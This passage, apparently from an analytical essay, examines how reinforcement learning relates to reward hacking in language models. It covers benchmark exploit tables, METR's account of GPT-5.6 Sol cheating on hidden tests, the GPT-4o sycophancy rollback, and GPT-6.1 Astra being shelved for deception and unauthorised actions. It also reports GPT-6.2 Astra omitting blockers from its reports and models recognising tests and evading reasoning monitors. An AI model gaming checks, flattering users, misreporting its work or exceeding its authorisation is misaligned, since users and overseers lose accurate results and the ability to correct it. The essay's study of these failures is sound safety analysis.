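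The most relevant comparison is between R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which share an architecture and pre-training. V3's later training relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, while R1-Zero went straight from the pre-trained model to reinforcement learning. The table also includes four other models. Success rates come from the main set of runs.

| Model | Task success | Exploits, standard tasks | Exploits, hard tasks |
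|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

R1-Zero exploited its environment 23 times as often as V3. Its success rate was 3.4 points higher, a difference of about one standard error. A developer who looked only at task success would have judged the two about equal or slightly preferred R1-Zero.

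The difference between R1-Zero and V3 may not be due only to more reinforcement learning, because R1-Zero also lacks V3's supervised fine-tuning, which may have taught V3 to do tasks in the way users expect. Thaman acknowledges that the whole post-training process differs. Even if the models differed only in the amount of reinforcement learning, comparing two of them couldn't show how exploits increase with optimization pressure.

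Thaman finds the same pattern at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, where models that rely more on reinforcement learning for reasoning had higher exploit rates. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the companies do not disclose how much reinforcement learning each commercial model received. Thaman puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the reasoning group and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the other, but the comparison does not show that the newer model had less of this training.

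V3's reported exploit rates for the four task families run from 0.4% to 0.8%, and these can't come from simply counting exploits. Each model did ten instances per family, or 60 separate steps, plus 35 longer chains of steps, so a single exploit in one family should produce a rate of at least 1%. The confidence intervals for the overall rates correspond to about 2 exploitative runs out of 275 for V3 and 38 for R1-Zero. A difference that large would remain after substantial rounding or reweighting.

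Across all thirteen models, the correlation between task success and exploit rate is about +0.26. With so few models, this is indistinguishable from zero, but it shows no sign that capability protects against reward hacking, as it did in SpecBench. o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded almost equally often, but only o3 had a substantial exploit rate.

The hard tasks had more data, tighter limits on time and memory, and the same opportunities to cheat. The median number of steps in an honest solution rose from 12 to 23, and every model's exploit rate went up. This fits the worked example, in which exploits make up a larger share of passes when honest solutions are rare. The two Claude 4.5 models had exploit rates of zero on the standard tasks, so a developer who tested only those tasks would have seen no exploits from either model. Their increases on the hard tasks are too small to be significant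 on their own.

### Removing the opportunity

Thaman also made the environment harder to exploit. The hardened version removed files the agent didn't need, varied intermediate results between runs, verified individual steps and protected the grading code. Together these changes cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. Task success barely moved, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Protecting the grader was the most effective single change, but on its own it only reduced exploits to 3.8%. (The 6.5% starting point is higher than the 4.6% average of the thirteen standard rates, so the two figures probably cover different sets of runs.)

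This result is encouraging for developers. Most of the exploits were unnecessary, since the models succeeded just as often without them. Once the answer file was gone, o3 solved the log task honestly. But hardening limits the agent's opportunities to cheat without changing its inclination to do so. Thaman expects the benefit to shrink as models learn to find subtler exploits.

Most of the models in this benchmark date from 2024 and 2025. Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI systems, has since reported very different rates for newer models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that, across Gray Swan's 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked its reward 0.8% of the time, compared with 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

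OpenAI's own tests also show a large improvement from one model to the next. In a test with difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the newer model's rate as 0%. This is good evidence that developers can make a model more capable and less prone to overstepping at the same time. But OpenAI designed the test after an incident from which it learned what to look for, and it doesn't report how the rate changed during reward training.

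### When cheating changes the capability score

Capability scores have so far failed to reveal hacking, and hacking can also make the scores wrong. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the model completes half the time. In a summary of its pre-release tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) reports that it could not settle on a figure because the model cheated so often.

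METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. The estimate then depended on what to do with those attempts:

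| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest. The Transformer news article *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the lowest figure as roughly on par with Claude Opus 4.6's, an older model.

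The way cheating is scored can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a long task. It solves the task honestly in three, fails honestly in two and cheats in five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if those attempts are discarded, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The task is beyond the model's 50% horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two.

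We want to know how often the model would have succeeded without cheating, and none of the three rules measures that. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model would have failed all of those attempts. Discarding the attempts assumes it would have succeeded on them as often as on the rest, although a model may cheat precisely when it is stuck. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

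The same ambiguity can hide an alignment tax. Suppose a model honestly solves 60 of 100 benchmark problems before further reward training, and afterwards solves 50 honestly and passes 10 others by cheating. The score is 60 both times, so a developer who pushes the reward harder as long as benchmark scores hold would continue, even though the model may have lost a sixth of its capabilities.

METR's usual rule would catch this, because the score would fall to 50. The rule therefore makes a benchmark better at warning developers, provided that somebody detects the cheating. But the developer still couldn't tell whether the model had lost the ability to solve those ten problems or had just stopped using it. Repeating the problems in a hardened environment would help the developer find out, much as blocking the words "I don't know" revealed the knowledge that Yue and Vance's models still had.

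Small leads on a benchmark are especially easy to produce by cheating. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that the model scored 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, against 88.0 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI also acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks" in its documentation for the model. If GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on one in a hundred of the tasks it passed, and GPT-5.5 on none, the lead would disappear once those passes were excluded. The article gives no evidence that this happened, but the score alone isn't enough to rule it out.

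METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Those scores would be independent support only if cheating had not inflated them too. METR also cautioned that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate it observed may not hold elsewhere.

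METR's broader November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Coding benchmarks use the same kind of automatic check that supplies an agent's reward, so steady scores on them are weak evidence of whether reward training has helped or harmed a model's judgment.

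## Deployed models that passed capability checks and misbehaved

Before releasing a model, a company usually supplements benchmarks with trials on real users and hands-on testing by its staff. Even together, these checks can fail to stop a badly behaved model, as OpenAI found when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

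### What OpenAI changed in GPT-4o

OpenAI often tests many small changes to training separately, then combines them into a single update. Its reinforcement learning reward combines several signals, such as whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The weight of each signal affects how the trained model behaves.

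The April update included changes to the use of customer feedback, to memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user between conversations) and to the freshness of the data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

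A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary reward scores correcting a user's false belief 0.5 units higher than agreeing with it, and each of three changes shifts that difference by 0.2 units in favour of agreeing. The reference model agrees 30% of the time, and η is 10 throughout.

| Changes included | Response with the higher reward | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
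| None | Correction, by 0.5 | 0.3% |
| Any one | Correction, by 0.3 | 2% |
| Any two | Correction, by 0.1 | 14% |
| All three | Agreement, by 0.1 | 54% |

Testing each change separately would show agreement on only 2% of these prompts. A change to memory or data might not alter the reward, but it would have the same effect here if it also multiplied the odds of agreement by about 7.4. The optimisation pressure is equal in every row, and the model becomes sycophantic because the developer has changed what it is rewarded for.

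Users rate replies to their own prompts, and Shapira and colleagues suspected that this would strengthen the bias towards agreement. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) quotes a similar view from John Schulman, who worked with Gao on the study of reward over-optimisation.

Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict the ratings, and that this model was too easy to over-optimise. That is plausible, but OpenAI's account does not describe such a model. His claim that reinforcement learning with several rewards will always optimise for the simplest one is too strong. In the idealised formula, only the weighted total of the rewards matters, although the easy gains may well come first in real training.

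In a shorter explanation published a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It also described thumbs ratings as part of how it normally teaches its models, so the new element in April was probably the extra reward rather than the use of ratings itself.

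### Four kinds of review

OpenAI reviewed the update in four ways before releasing it. In the A/B tests, it gave the new model to a small number of users to compare their reactions with those of people using the old one.

| Review | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
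| Expert testing | How the model felt to experienced staff in conversation | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide and health | OpenAI gives no separate result |
| A/B tests | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Users seemed to like the model |

The offline evaluations tested behaviour as well as capability, and OpenAI says the behavioural ones in particular generally looked good. But none of the evaluations it used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. Its researchers were already studying related problems, such as mirroring and emotional reliance, but that work had not yet become part of the release process. Adding behavioural tests evidently helps only if they cover the behaviour that changes.

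The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly covered deliberate misuse of the model, whereas sycophancy can harm someone who asks for advice in good faith. OpenAI was also working to extend its tests for hallucination and deception, but it used them mainly to track overall progress, not to block a launch.

Sycophancy could make a model look better in the A/B tests, because they measured thumbs ratings, which OpenAI had just added to the reward. Lu and colleagues' experiments likewise used GPT-4's judgments for both the reward and the evaluation. Suppose one conversation in ten invites sycophancy, and flattery raises the share of positive ratings in those conversations from 60% to 80%. If the share elsewhere stays at 70%, the overall share rises from 69% to 71%, and the new model appears slightly better.

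The remaining check was hands-on testing by experts. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had not explicitly made it part of this testing, and some testers were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these concerns and the favourable numbers. It released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

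Lambert is fairly sympathetic to OpenAI. He estimates that it had hundreds of signals to check, and notes that models often seem odd in ways that are hard to pin down. A company that held back every update that made a tester uneasy might release very little. OpenAI does not say how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so we can't tell how much weight those doubts deserved at the time. A stronger criticism of the decision is that hundreds of good results are weak evidence about sycophancy if none of them measures it.

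### Release and rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It watched early usage and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, staff tried to reduce the damage quickly by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before a conversation. On Monday 28 April they started restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

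The speed of this response is a reason to push rewards harder, since a developer who can undo a bad update within days has less to lose from trying one. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so many people could have received bad advice even in a few days. The developer also has to notice the problem before undoing the update. This model was so sycophantic that the problem became obvious over a weekend, but a rise in agreement from 2% to 14%, as in the second and third rows of the example, might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

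Feedback could help cause the fault and later expose it because a rating applies to one reply, and someone can enjoy each compliment but still come to distrust a model that praises everything. OpenAI's remark about interactions changing over time fits this explanation. The company said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback. That should reduce the reward for flattery, but long-term satisfaction is still a proxy. A user with a mistaken belief could stay satisfied for months with a model that never challenges it.

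### How far the GPT-4o case goes

The GPT-4o update is good evidence that favourable scores do not guarantee good behaviour. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of optimisation pressure. OpenAI said results "generally looked good" but gave no scores from before and after the update, so some abilities may have declined slightly. The company also called its explanation an early assessment. Separating the effects of just three changes would require training eight models, one for each combination.

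The change in the reward also complicates the comparison. If the thumbs ratings reduced the influence of a signal that had discouraged sycophancy, the model could have become more sycophantic at the same η or a lower one. OpenAI has not said that it used a capability-preserving optimiser, so the case doesn't test whether one would have helped. Nothing obvious would have caused such an optimiser to intervene, since the maths and coding evaluations looked fine.

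Lambert suggests that the new model may have been a far better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. If so, the favourable scores may have been mostly accurate for the tasks they covered. The model would still have been unsafe to release, because many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. OpenAI says this use was not a primary focus and was less common even a year earlier. A set of tests can therefore become inadequate when people start using a model for something else, even if the model itself doesn't change.

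### What OpenAI did afterwards

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, consider an opt-in trial phase for some releases, and describe the known limitations of even small updates.

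Later releases partly support this. OpenAI did not proactively announce the April 2025 update, and admitted that its release notes lacked detail. But for a later update to existing models, it published a full system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (7 October 2026), which reports how it tested the models' capabilities and safety. The card has sections on hallucination, mental health and deceptive interactions with users. One of the deception tests uses a broken search tool, presumably to check whether the model admits that it could not search.

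Tests for sycophancy are harder to find. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a long alignment chapter that covers obeying restrictions, deception about coding work, misbehaviour in realistic jobs and communication between agents. No heading in that chapter, or in those on health and hallucinations, names sycophancy. OpenAI may include it under another heading, such as the mental health tests, which use simulated users. But readers can't tell from the headings whether a model has become more or less inclined to agree with people's mistakes, the fault that prompted the promises.

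There is better evidence that a model's behaviour can now stop it from advancing. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that a model had to pass before staff could use it. The company did not release its next flagship model to the public.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it had shelved the release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in OpenAI's own testing. In some tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized task without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

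The model had meanwhile become more capable. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was better at completing complex tasks and less prone to stopping before the work was finished, which OpenAI calls model laziness. A developer who followed the working rule and checked only whether capability had held would have had good reason to continue.

These two changes could have a common cause. Suppose training rewards an agent for finishing tasks, and it can finish one of them only by using a service that the user hasn't authorised. The agent ought to stop and ask, but stopping earns no reward. If the reference model uses the service in 5% of attempts and stops in the rest, a one-unit reward for finishing would raise that share to 51% at η = 3. On tasks that the agent can finish by permitted means, the same reward would mostly produce welcome persistence.

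That is only a hypothesis about GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain told the Wall Street Journal, which first reported the decision, that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. But the news reports describe the model's strengths and faults without giving scores, and OpenAI had not found the root cause when it shelved the release. Nobody outside the company can say whether the reward was flawed, the model was trained harder on the same reward, or the cause lay elsewhere.

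OpenAI's planned remedy suggests that it did not blame the base model. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company intended to keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. Pursuing a reward can therefore also make a model safer, but this remedy depends on the reward detecting unauthorised actions and false reports, and a model might learn to hide whatever the reward misses.

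OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra but released other models in the series. It released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, describing its intelligence as close to Astra's at a fifth of the price, and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed that Astra had been held back because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. It also asks for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases.

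This is an encouraging contrast with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2025 with favourable numbers and a vague sense that something was wrong. In 2026 it had tests of the relevant behaviours and acted on the results despite the gain in capability. But better tests may not fully explain the different decision, because OpenAI was also under much more pressure to be careful after its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July.

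### Models on either side of GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, released at the start of September, is the best example of progress in both capability and behaviour. OpenAI reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, in about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% in about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Between the two models, the rate of overstepping in OpenAI's test of authorised targets fell to zero. OpenAI also found GPT-6 Astra significantly harder to jailbreak, or trick into giving forbidden help.

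There is some reason to doubt the behavioural half of this result. Transformer highlighted system card findings that GPT-6 Astra was remarkably aware of being tested and much harder to monitor than earlier models. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. If a model misbehaved in 10% of ordinary situations but recognised 90% of tests and behaved perfectly in those, its measured rate would be 1%. A hundred test runs would then show no misbehaviour about 37% of the time. OpenAI's result probably does partly reflect a real improvement, but the zero is less reassuring than it would be for a model that couldn't recognise tests.

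The same concern applies much less to capability scores, because a model has to solve a difficult problem to get credit for it, whether or not it knows it is being watched. It could deliberately do badly, but that would make the score too low. So when both capability and behaviour scores improve, the evidence for greater capability is usually stronger than the evidence for better behaviour.

The next public Astra model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. According to the Romanian news report *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026), OpenAI said that it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at a significantly lower cost per task. According to OpenAI's summary of the behavioural tests, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most of them but was more likely to leave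 out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

An agent might find that it can't run a program's tests, then describe the program as finished without mentioning the problem. This kind of omission could matter a great deal to someone relying on the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", which appears to cover this failing. Capability rose between the two releases while one form of honesty got worse, and OpenAI released the model anyway, so behavioural regressions don't automatically block a launch. OpenAI's summary gives the direction of the change but not its size, so it is hard to judge whether the company applied the same standard as it had to GPT-6.1 Astra.

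GPT-6.2 Astra also had the lowest reward hacking rate of the four models in Gray Swan's tests. The other three came from other companies, so the result doesn't show an improvement over GPT-6 Astra. It does show that a model can do well on one measure of misbehaviour while getting worse on another. Replacing a capability benchmark with a single behavioural one could therefore mislead a developer in much the same way.

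thezvi reads the unchanged alignment scores pessimistically. He expects such tests to become more misleading over time, so that a similar score implies a less trustworthy model. OpenAI gives him some grounds for this, because it found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised tests, and found it better in some cases at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It also saw a decline in jailbreak resistance during development, which it partly corrected before release. None of this measures how far the alignment scores overstate the model's behaviour in ordinary use, so his conclusion is a reasonable suspicion and no more.

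All of these models come from one company, so they can't show how often models across the industry pass capability checks and still misbehave. They also differ in far more than the strength of reward training. A clearer answer would require outsiders to follow a single model through its training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to give independent assessors access to some of the same resources as its own researchers, including model checkpoints and training data, which could make this possible. Among the assessors, METR will examine alignment and monitoring with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment evaluations.
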